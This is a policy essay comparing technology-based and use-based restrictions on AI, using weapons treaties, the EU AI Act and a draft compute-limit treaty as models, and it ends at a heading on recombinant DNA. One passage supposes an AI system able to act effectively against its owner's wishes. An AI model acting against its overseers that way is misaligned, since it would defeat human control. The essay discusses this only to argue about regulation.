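# Restricting classes of AI systems regardless of use: weapons treaties and research controls as models

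## What it means to restrict a technology and not its use

A technology-based control restricts making or holding a kind of system, whatever its owner intends, while a use-based control restricts what people may do with a system that remains legal. Most traffic law is use-based, since it lets people own cars but prohibits acts such as drunk driving. The central promise of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is technology-based, since the states that joined without nuclear weapons agreed not to make or acquire any nuclear explosives, even for peaceful work such as excavation.

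The European Union restricts a use of AI. Since 2 December 2026 it has prohibited AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Image generators as such remain legal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2026) would restrict the technology itself. This draft agreement, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, would forbid anyone to build a new AI model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A hospital and an army would face the same limit, and both could keep using the AI they already had.

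The two kinds of restriction can be hard to tell apart. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the EU statute, includes a new ban under which a supplier breaks the law if the system's intended purpose is to produce the forbidden images, or if its design makes them a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards against them are inadequate. The second test depends on what the system can do, but it is still use-based in the sense meant here, because the same generator with adequate safeguards is lawful.

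States are bad at predicting how a new technology will develop, so a rule written around technical details can stop covering what it was meant to cover within a few years. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that early bans on new weapons are more successful when they address intent. Its example is the ban on blinding lasers, which covers lasers designed to blind people permanently and sets no limit on a laser's power. But intent is hard to observe. The real worry behind several Cold War treaties was nuclear warheads, but the treaties limited whole classes of missiles because a missile is easier to see than its payload. AI makes both problems worse because it changes quickly and nobody can tell from outside a machine what its software can do.

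### How developers make an AI model

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The biggest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. In a training run, computers feed the model a vast body of text, images or other data and adjust the parameters a little at a time, so that the model's outputs come closer to the ones wanted. Because programmers don't write the parameters by hand, Scher and colleagues stress, they can't look up a line of code to see why the model made a given choice, or how it would act in a situation unlike its training. It is therefore hard for a legislator who wants to ban a capability to know in advance which training runs will produce it.

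After the first long training run, developers train the model further on smaller, more selective material, such as example answers, human ratings or problems with checkable solutions. This stage, called post-training, turns a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions or works through a proof. Another company that holds the finished model's parameters can later fine-tune it, which means training it a little more for a special purpose, without repeating the expensive first run.

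Running a trained model is called inference. Producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but the computation adds up across millions of users. Recent models that reason at length before answering also use more computation per answer than older ones.

Developers measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. They carry out these steps on specialised chips. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. One H100 at full speed would thus need

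10²⁴ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁹ seconds,

or about 32 years, to reach the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A thousand of them would need 12 days, or a little over three weeks at the half-speed that is nearer to normal practice. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, roughly $500,000 for sixteen, those thousand chips would cost some $31 million. A run of that size is out of reach for a hobbyist and easy for a large company.

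Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), conclude that rules on computing power have more effect when a model is trained than when it is run, because training requires a developer to gather thousands of chips in one effort. Once the model is trained, its file can spread. They cite Meta's language model LLaMA, whose parameters leaked onto an internet forum despite the company's attempts to limit access. They also note that an openly available equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared after 14 months.

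### The stages at which a control can apply

Lamberth and Scharre define arms control as agreement among states to control the research, development, production, fielding or employment of weapons, and they sort treaties by the stage each one reaches. Non-proliferation treaties apply earliest and try to keep states from getting the underlying technology. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions forbid developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons but don't restrict the underlying technology. Limitation treaties allow production but cap the numbers. New START, for example, capped American and Russian nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026. The rules on how armies may use a weapon in war apply at the last stage.

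A sixth stage, transfer, is useful for AI because export rules are a major means of controlling technology. The civilian words "deployment" and "use" also suit AI better than "fielding" and "employment". The proposals in the table come from Scher and colleagues.

| Stage | What it means for AI | A control at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Work on algorithms and training methods | Proposed limits on research that advances towards superintelligence |
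| Development | The training run | Proposed ban on new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Production | Making chips; copying a finished model | Proposed tracking of newly made AI chips |
| Transfer | Exporting chips; selling or publishing parameters | US export controls of October 2022 on AI chips bound for China |
| Deployment | Putting a model on the market | EU duties on providers of the largest models |
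| Use | What people do with the model | EU ban on inferring employees' emotions |

Technology-based controls apply mostly to research and development, but also to production and transfer where chips or finished models change hands. Use-based controls apply to the stages in the last two rows.

The weapons scheme fits AI badly in one respect, because a model can be copied onto a storage drive, while a second missile has to be built in a factory. A numerical cap like New START's therefore has no useful counterpart for models, though it has one for chips. Anyone who wants to restrict AI as a technology has to act before the model exists, by restricting the training run, the hardware, or the research behind both.

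How much control hardware provides is disputed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) discusses three contrasts between nuclear weapons and AI that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison drew in 2023. Governments built nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons require large physical infrastructure, while AI is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. Nuclear weapons developed over decades, while AI can advance during a single negotiation. The first and third contrasts hold. The second is only half right for the most capable models, because training them takes thousands of scarce chips, and Scher and colleagues' whole scheme depends on that. The second contrast accurately describes algorithms and finished models, which is why their draft also has to restrict research.

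A broader objection is that AI is too general to restrict. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states giving up industrialisation, and they doubt that a regime to "bottle up" AI could work. They would start with particular military applications. But they also think that restricting access to large-scale computing could be especially effective in denying someone the most advanced capabilities, and that it would work even if some chips leaked. Their argument is therefore a strong objection to banning "AI", but a much weaker one to banning a narrow class of systems that needs a great deal of hardware.

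A narrow class defined by a technical feature can stop matching the danger as methods change, because the feature is only a proxy for that danger. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, calls the result "governance misspecification", meaning that a law still applies exactly as written but no longer serves its purpose. The review holds that regulators usually do better to define systems by what they can do or how they affect society than by how engineers make them.

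### Both kinds of control in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, contains both types of rule. The current text includes the changes made by the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026.

The EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices restricts how AI is used, so the same software could be legal for one purpose and illegal for another. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer the emotions of staff or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a particular missing person. Even then, they normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. A system that scores people on their social behaviour is illegal if the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of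 life.

Under the provision reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one able to perform a wide range of tasks, has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, ten times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. This presumption applies regardless of which customers the provider has in mind. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, and it can amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Providers of models classified in either way must test them, assess and reduce the risks they pose to society at large, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion.

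This second part of the Act uses a technical threshold, as a technology-based control would, but crossing 10²⁵ FLOP only brings duties. No amount of computation makes a training run illegal. The Act also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market or enters service, apart from tests in real-world conditions. Other exemptions depend on purpose. They cover models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security ends. The Act therefore gives a state little means of preventing a dangerous model from being created, but it does provide a working precedent for writing a quantity of computation into binding law.

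Most of these rules already apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the original prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, with enforcement of both from 2 August 2026. The requirements for "high-risk" systems follow in December 2027 and August 2028. Whether a system is "high-risk" depends largely on where it is used, such as in hiring or schooling.

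### The call for a prohibition on superintelligence

The best-known demand for a technology-based control on AI is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a short public statement of October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, organised it. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which it describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that the development "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

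Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the first signatories included Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had organised an earlier open letter on extinction risk, counted five Nobel laureates among them and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center wrote about the statement.

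The statement's prohibition covers development, so it would apply before anyone has a system to use or misuse. Unusually for a prohibition, it is temporary in principle, and its end depends on the state of knowledge and public opinion. The statement does not specify who would decide when scientists agree, how public support would be measured, or which training runs would break the rule.

Scher and colleagues present their draft as one example of how such a prohibition could work in practice, and it restricts a far wider class of systems than superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the draft's limit, and nobody considers it superintelligent. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because no one knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. Someone who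 signed the statement with only superintelligence in mind might well object to a restriction this broad. The draft's own list of drawbacks includes forgone beneficial AI capabilities and losses to industry and financial markets.

As of December 2026, no binding treaty restricts the development of AI. Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for one did not yet exist. They consider national law a poor substitute, because they estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped, they estimate that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

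## Choosing between a ban on the system and a ban on the purpose: weapons treaties

There is no binding treaty on AI development to copy, so anyone drafting one has to borrow from treaties on other dangerous things. The drafter must first decide whether to ban a thing or a purpose. States have done both, and both approaches have sometimes gone wrong.

### Nuclear explosives, including peaceful ones

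In the 1960s American engineers were studying nuclear explosions as a way to dig canals and build dams. The negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore had to decide whether a state without nuclear weapons could develop explosives for such work, and they decided that it could not. Under Article II, as published in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, each of these states undertakes "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", which rules out even a bomb for digging canals. Article IV protects their right to use nuclear energy for other peaceful purposes, such as running power reactors.

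Adrian Fisher, an American negotiator, gave the reasons at the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva conference where the treaty was negotiated. He argued that a state that develops a nuclear explosive for any purpose inevitably acquires the ability to make a weapon. He also argued that a country starting from nothing could not justify the cost of developing explosives for excavation, so other states could hardly accept that its purposes were only peaceful. Excavation would need advanced thermonuclear devices, he said, because simpler fission explosives release too much radioactivity and consume material too expensive for moving earth. The United States had worked on the problem for years without demonstrating an application that was both technically sound and economical.

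To compensate states that gave up the devices, Article V of the treaty obliges its parties to make any benefits of peaceful explosions available to them, at a price that excludes the cost of research and development. In principle, a country could therefore renounce the devices and still have them used to dig a canal. The ban has never applied to the five states that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

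India did not sign the treaty, and its suppliers relied on a promise about purpose. Canada provided the CIRUS research reactor and the United States provided its heavy water, under agreements that limited India to peaceful uses. *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (National Security Archive, 2011) includes declassified documents showing that American officials saw the weakness in this arrangement. In October 1970 the State Department warned India that nobody could distinguish a peaceful nuclear explosion from a weapons test, and that a test would be incompatible with the agreements. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave a similar warning about Canadian plutonium. By February 1972 the State Department's intelligence analysts expected India to argue that a "peaceful" explosive was consistent with its agreements.

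India exploded a nuclear device underground at Pokhran on 18 May 1974. Two hours later, the Indian foreign secretary told an American diplomat that it had been a peaceful nuclear explosion, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*. Canada stopped supplying India with reactor fuel and equipment, and the Soviet Union supplied them instead. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had helped to lead the project, told an Indian news agency that "the Pokhran test was a bomb", as quoted in the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001).

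A ban on all nuclear explosives would have prevented the later argument over whether India had kept its word. Under the supply agreements India could claim that it had, whereas under Article II any nuclear explosive device would have been a breach, even before anyone set it off and whatever India called it. The ban would not have made the device easier to find, though. American agencies gave India's nuclear work a low priority, and in August 1972, about five weeks before Indira Gandhi approved construction of the device, they put the chance that India had decided to test at "roughly even".

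### Missiles defined by range and payload

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty defined the missiles it banned by their range and how they were launched. Under Article I, in the copy published by the Reagan Library (1987), the United States and the Soviet Union each had to "eliminate its intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles, not have such systems thereafter". The two classes together covered ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains that the ban applied to nuclear and conventional missiles alike, and exempted missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The two governments could keep the warheads for use on other systems, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, but had to destroy the missiles, which inspectors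 could see and count.

Negotiators still had to define range, since a government could dispute it. For any ballistic missile not already named in the treaty, they used the greatest distance its owner had tested it to. For a cruise missile, they used the distance it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel. If one missile of a type fell into a banned class, every missile of that type did too. Once a country had tested or deployed a type for delivering weapons, all missiles of that type counted as weapons, so neither side could exempt a particular missile by saying it was meant for something else.

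Even this treaty made a few exceptions based on purpose. It allowed missiles that a country had developed and tested solely to intercept objects away from the earth's surface. It also allowed booster rockets for research, but under conditions that the other side could check. Each side could have no more than 35 launchers for them, all fixed, above ground and at sites named in advance.

Each country had three years to eliminate its intermediate-range missiles and 18 months to eliminate its shorter-range ones. Lamberth and Scharre class the treaty among agreements that worked for a time and then collapsed. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking it with a new ground-launched cruise missile. The dispute was about the missile's range and launcher, and nobody had to establish what Russia wanted it for.

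The Missile Technology Control Regime applies a similar rule to exports. The United States and six other countries founded this informal arrangement in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Its most strictly controlled class, Category I, includes complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Under the regime's *Guidelines for transfer*, governments show particular restraint in exporting these items "regardless of their purpose", with "a strong presumption to deny such transfers". They do not authorise any exports of factories for Category I items.

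The regime ignores purpose for Category I items because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead. The guidelines promise not to impede national space programmes, provided those programmes could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. Purpose matters for items below Category I. If a government judges that a buyer intends to use any missile, or any listed part, to deliver such weapons, the same presumption of denial applies. The regime therefore controls a small top class by technology and a much larger class by use.

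Drones have made the top class, Category I, harder to maintain. The regime excludes manned aircraft, but a large surveillance drone can easily exceed the Category I thresholds of 300 kilometres in range and 500 kilograms in payload. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) reports that the United States began proposing looser rules for some drones in 2017. In 2020 it began on its own to treat selected Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour as less restricted Category II items. The Biden administration kept that policy. In September 2025 the State Department went further and announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft.

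The motive was largely commercial. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites an official who wanted the United States to become the leading drone supplier instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China. It also cites a Reuters report that the change would make it possible to sell Saudi Arabia more than 100 MQ-9 drones. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the presumption of denial itself is out of date, and that spreading American missiles and drones to chosen partners now helps security. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that relaxing the rule for drones might legitimise relaxing it for conventionally armed missiles too.

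The Congressional Research Service reports that many experts still regard the regime's standards as effective. But its history shows a weakness of bans on a system. The founders defined the restricted class by range and payload, and that class later came to include a valuable product with no necessary connection to nuclear weapons. Countries outside the regime could sell that product. The range and payload limits never changed, but the United States changed how it applied them.

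### Chemicals and microbes

A ban on toxic chemicals regardless of their use would shut down much of industry, but the prohibition on poison gas before the First World War failed because it was too narrow. It covered only gas released from projectiles, as Lamberth and Scharre recount, so Germany's release of chlorine from canisters at the Second Battle of Ypres in 1915 was technically allowed.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 avoids both problems by defining a chemical weapon according to its purpose, an approach called the general purpose criterion. In the wording published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, chemical weapons include "toxic chemicals and their precursors, except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the convention. The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent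 with such purposes". The permitted purposes are industry, farming, medicine, research and other peaceful work; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

The clauses are ordered so that a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose. The wording on types and quantities lets inspectors check the stated purpose against physical evidence. A water company can easily explain a tank of chlorine, but an army that stores the same tank beside empty shells would find it harder. A few grams of nerve agent may be reasonable in a laboratory that tests protective masks, but several tonnes would not be.

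The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* gives two reasons for this approach. Most toxic chemicals have both civil and military uses, and the drafters also wanted to cover chemicals that nobody had yet invented. Chlorine illustrates the first reason. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* points out that chlorine is on none of the convention's lists and that industry uses it worldwide, yet attackers have used it as a weapon in recent years. Those attacks were plainly illegal under the general purpose criterion.

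The convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors must check, not what counts as a weapon. The OPCW's *Science For Diplomats Annex on Chemicals* (2019) gives the guidelines for Schedule 1, the strictest. Governments should consider whether anyone has developed or used a chemical as a weapon, whether it otherwise poses a high risk because of its potential for prohibited activities, and whether it has little or no lawful use. The convention comes close to a technology-based control for these chemicals because, with small exceptions, a state may produce them only for a few permitted purposes and mainly at one small facility. States can amend the schedules without changing the general purpose criterion.

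In chemistry, inspectors can check a rule about purpose because they can identify the plants that matter. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the American negotiator Donald Mahley, who was arguing against using the same approach for biology, observed that economics confines production of the critical ingredients for chemical weapons to a limited number of plants. Those ingredients are toxic and corrosive, so the plants also need recognisable equipment. Governments can therefore list every such plant, and inspectors can visit each one repeatedly. If inspectors find one that is not on the list, they have reason to be suspicious.

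Lamberth and Scharre count the Chemical Weapons Convention among the most effective arms control agreements, though some states have violated it. They credit both its drafting and the fact that chemical weapons are not especially useful to a modern army, since states more readily give up weapons of low military value. Nuclear-armed states have kept their weapons, even though these cause far worse suffering.

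The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar definition and a much worse record. Its members promise never to develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins unless both the kind and the amount have a peaceful justification, such as protection or the prevention of disease, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention*. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that the ban on agents is therefore not absolute. A state may keep a lethal microbe to develop a vaccine against it. The convention includes no inspections.

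The Soviet Union exploited that gap. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Britain's original draft banned research and provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions. At the end of 1971, a few months before the convention opened for signature, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its weapons programme. The programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities, in addition to a large military test site. Some belonged to the agriculture and health ministries and others to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Seven or eight plants were ready to begin making agents in a crisis, and together they could have produced thousands of tons within a year of an order.

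Western governments obtained a detailed account only when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then raised the matter with Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew of the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it. Three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

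Without inspections, a government that complied could not prove it either. After President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that a secret programme continued. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former officials that these messages did not influence the Soviet decision, but Moscow had no way under the convention to check whether they were true.

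The Soviet programme was illegal under the definition as written, because capacity for thousands of tons of biological agents has no peaceful justification. The definition was therefore not to blame for the programme, but it did make the missing inspections very hard to add later. Governments negotiated over an inspection protocol for more than six years, until the United States rejected it in July 2001 and the talks collapsed, as Whitehair and Brugger reported at the time.

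Mahley objected that inspectors would have nothing useful to look for. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and their number and locations kept changing. Almost any sizeable biological laboratory could turn to weapons work. Governments would therefore declare an almost random selection of sites, inspectors would visit a random sample of those, and most visits would be in countries unlikely to cheat. American officials had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce accurate or complete information. A visit could also reveal a company's production methods or weaken defences against biological attack.

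Supporters of the protocol hoped only that declarations, routine visits and challenge inspections would together make a government less sure that it could hide a weapons programme. Mahley also acknowledged that he had an interest to defend, because the United States had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described and so had the most secrets at risk. But the central point about recognisable sites does not depend on American interests, and it explains why similar wording has worked better for chemicals than for microbes.

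### Where "development" begins

A ban on a system also has to specify the stage of work at which it applies, because a weapon starts as an idea and then an experiment before anyone builds it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, led to a long dispute about where that stage was. In Article V, quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, each side agreed "not to develop, test, or deploy ABM systems or components" based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile platforms on land. The treaty did not forbid research, but firing a new laser in a laboratory could count as either research or development.

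Gerard Smith, who led the American negotiators, explained to the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development began when a prototype moved from the laboratory to field testing. The ban started there because field tests could be verified from a distance. According to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, the two sides monitored compliance by national technical means, which meant satellites and other remote sensors. These could detect a missile or laser test in the open but could not show what scientists were doing indoors. If the treaty had banned laboratory work, a side that complied would have had no way to check whether the other side was complying too.

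The issue became urgent after March 1983, when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles, including some defences based in space. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* describes two views of how far permitted work could go. Under the stricter view, work had to stop at field testing, while the looser view allowed it to continue until deployment.

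In October 1985 the administration opened a second dispute, over which technologies the ban covered. It argued that Article V applied only to the kinds of system that existed in 1972. It said newer kinds, such as lasers, came under a separate statement attached to the treaty, which called for the two sides to discuss limits if such systems appeared. Under this "broad" interpretation, the United States could develop and test a laser weapon in space but not deploy one. Opponents answered that Article V covered all systems, present and future.

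The narrow reading still allowed the programme to do a good deal of work. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which favoured the broad reading, acknowledged that the administration had pursued a vigorous research programme under the narrow one. The work was mainly conceptual design and laboratory testing, with field tests planned for fixed land-based components. Congress refused to pay for tests outside the narrow reading. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

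Each side could see when the other crossed the field-testing line, but both could make a lot of progress without crossing it. A designer of AI controls faces a similar choice between restricting large training runs, which correspond to field tests, and restricting work on algorithms, which corresponds to laboratory work. The second dispute shows the risk of definitions that leave room to argue that future methods are exempt.

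### Telling lawful and unlawful versions apart in time

A ban on a purpose protects people only if someone can discover that purpose before the damage occurs. This suggests that whoever designs the rule should ban the thing itself when outsiders cannot tell the lawful version from the unlawful one in time to act. India's purpose, for example, became clear enough only after it had shown that it could build a bomb.

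In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine why states manage to control some technologies and not others. Almost all technology has both civil and military uses, so dual use alone cannot explain the difference. They compare technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civil uses and by how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the wider economy. When the uses look alike, inspectors need more intrusive access to detect a violation, and that access exposes more secrets if the technology is deeply integrated. Agreement is hardest when a technology has both problems.

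Applied alone, the test would lead to a ban on microbes, so a designer must also ask what society would lose by giving up the whole class.

| Treaty | Can outsiders tell lawful from unlawful in time? | Loss from banning the whole class | What the treaty restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No: a peaceful explosive is also a bomb | Small: no proven civil application | The thing |
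| INF Treaty | Poorly: the warhead is out of sight | Moderate: other launch methods remained | The thing |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, Category I | Poorly: a space rocket can carry a warhead | Larger since big drones became valuable | The thing, at export |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Usually: few plants, with recognisable equipment | Enormous | The purpose |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Rarely: thousands of similar laboratories | Enormous | The purpose |

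The first and fourth rows are easy cases because the answers to both questions favor the same kind of ban. Biology is the hard case, since a rule about purpose is difficult to check and a ban on the agents themselves would block too much legitimate work. Five treaties are too few to prove a general rule, and each also depended on politics and on how useful the weapon was. The two questions are still more helpful for choosing between precedents for AI than asking whether AI resembles nuclear weapons.

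### Applying the test to AI

AI looks closer to biology than to chemistry on the first question. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one, because the difference is in the software. They add that a state could update its software after inspectors leave, far faster than it could build a missile.

A rough calculation shows how fast. Suppose that a developer holds a lawful model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and that adapting it to a forbidden purpose takes another 1 per cent of that computation. On a thousand H100 chips at half speed, the adaptation would take

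10²² ÷ (1,000 × 4.95 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 20,000 seconds,

or less than six hours. The 1 per cent is only an assumption, but at ten times that figure the answer is still under three days. Some changes of purpose need no training at all, because the owner simply gives the model a different task. Inspectors who visit every month have little chance of catching either.

This problem mainly affects agreements between states about activities they can hide. A government that regulates its own companies often has less difficulty. If an employer uses AI to infer the emotions of its staff, some of them will probably notice, and a court can order the employer to stop and to pay compensation. Rules about use can work well when people witness the use and someone can repair the harm.

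Lamberth and Scharre are most persuasive on the second question, what would be lost under a ban. They compare AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine. They recount that between 1868 and 1936 the European powers signed a series of agreements on submarines, aircraft, poison gas and exploding bullets, none of which tried to stop the spread of chemistry or engines. Some failed badly. Under the law of the time, a submarine had to surface and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking the ship, which left it exposed to armed merchant ships. The rules broke down because of how the weapons turned out to work in war, not because states had trouble defining a submarine. Lamberth and Scharre draw on this history when they favor limiting particular military applications of AI.

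However, they also find evidence against rules about use: armies have obeyed complete bans on a weapon better than rules that allow it in some circumstances. Where software is invisible, they suggest restricting a visible object instead. If governments feared swarms of small drones that choose their own human targets, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. This would be a technology-based control modelled on the INF Treaty, but applied to the body of the drone instead of the missile.

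In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue against relying on restrictions. They regard AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They urge governments to reform their institutions, and they call resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

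Their argument bears on the words "in time". If a new capability takes years to spread through hospitals, companies and armies, regulators have years to see which uses cause harm and to write rules for them. Resilience also allows more time to respond, because a hospital that can keep working during a cyberattack can cope with a slower response from the police. It helps against systems that no treaty covers too, such as models already in circulation. The argument is weaker for harm that does not depend on organisations adapting, because a single group with a capable model could act within days.

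Supporters of technology-based controls reply that some systems are dangerous whatever their purpose. One version of this argument is that a model good enough at biology and programming to help a hospital can also help an attacker, and its developer cannot easily supply one ability without the other. Lamberth and Scharre accept this premise, describing highly capable general models as inherently dual use, with abilities relevant to cyber, chemical and biological attacks built in by default. The argument closely resembles Fisher's about nuclear explosives, because in both cases the lawful developer acquires the dangerous capability along the way.

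The other version concerns control. The general purpose criterion works because chlorine does nothing until a person releases it, so the law can focus on that person's intentions. If an AI system were capable enough to act effectively against its owner's wishes, an inspector could learn little about the danger from the owner's intentions. A well-meaning laboratory could cause a disaster without breaking any rule about purpose. This worry motivates the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Use-based rules do not adequately address it, so their defenders have to argue that such systems are unlikely or far off, or that other safeguards will contain them.

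The analogy with nuclear explosives is weak in two ways. Everyone at Geneva knew what a nuclear explosive would do, whereas a limit on AI training has to be set without knowing what each model will do, so it covers many harmless ones. Fisher could also say that peaceful explosions were nearly worthless, but the civil value of advanced AI is large and growing. The history of drones suggests that governments will look for ways to exempt lawful products from a restricted class as those products become more valuable.

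A treaty on AI could reduce that pressure by borrowing from Article V. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let people keep the AI they already have, which would partly substitute for the systems they give up. A treaty could go further and let a supervised international body run more advanced models and sell the answers to every member at cost. AI suits this arrangement better than excavation did, because a user in another country needs only an internet connection. The problem of control would remain, since the body would hold a system of the kind that people fear. The arrangement would also revive an old complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that a few parties keep what the rest renounce.

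The two approaches can be combined. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, member states presume they will deny exports of a small class of the most sensitive items and judge other exports by their purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention nearly bans Schedule 1 chemicals, while its rules for ordinary chemicals depend on what people intend to do with them. The equivalent for AI would be to restrict the few training runs that could produce the most dangerous systems, whatever their purpose, and to rely on use-based rules and investment in resilience for everything else. The argument that some systems are dangerous regardless of purpose gives no reason to restrict a small model that sorts medical scans.

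Such a design depends on the boundary of the top class, and so on who may interpret it. Under the MTCR guidelines, each export decision remains "the sole and sovereign judgement" of the government concerned, so the United States could reclassify its drones without anyone's consent. An AI treaty that left interpretation to each member would let a government reclassify a promising model in the same way.

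## Choosing how to limit research: precedents from biology

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not restrict laboratory work because neither side could observe the other's. An AI agreement may have to restrict research, since better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips. In biology, scientists, funders and legislators have limited research since the 1970s, using five main tools.

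In a voluntary pause, scientists agree among themselves to postpone certain experiments. A funding ban stops public money for the work but leaves it legal. Under a licensing system, nobody may do the work without a regulator's approval. Containment levels allow the work only in laboratories with safeguards that fit the risk. A criminal ban makes the work an offence, whoever pays for it.

### Recombinant DNA

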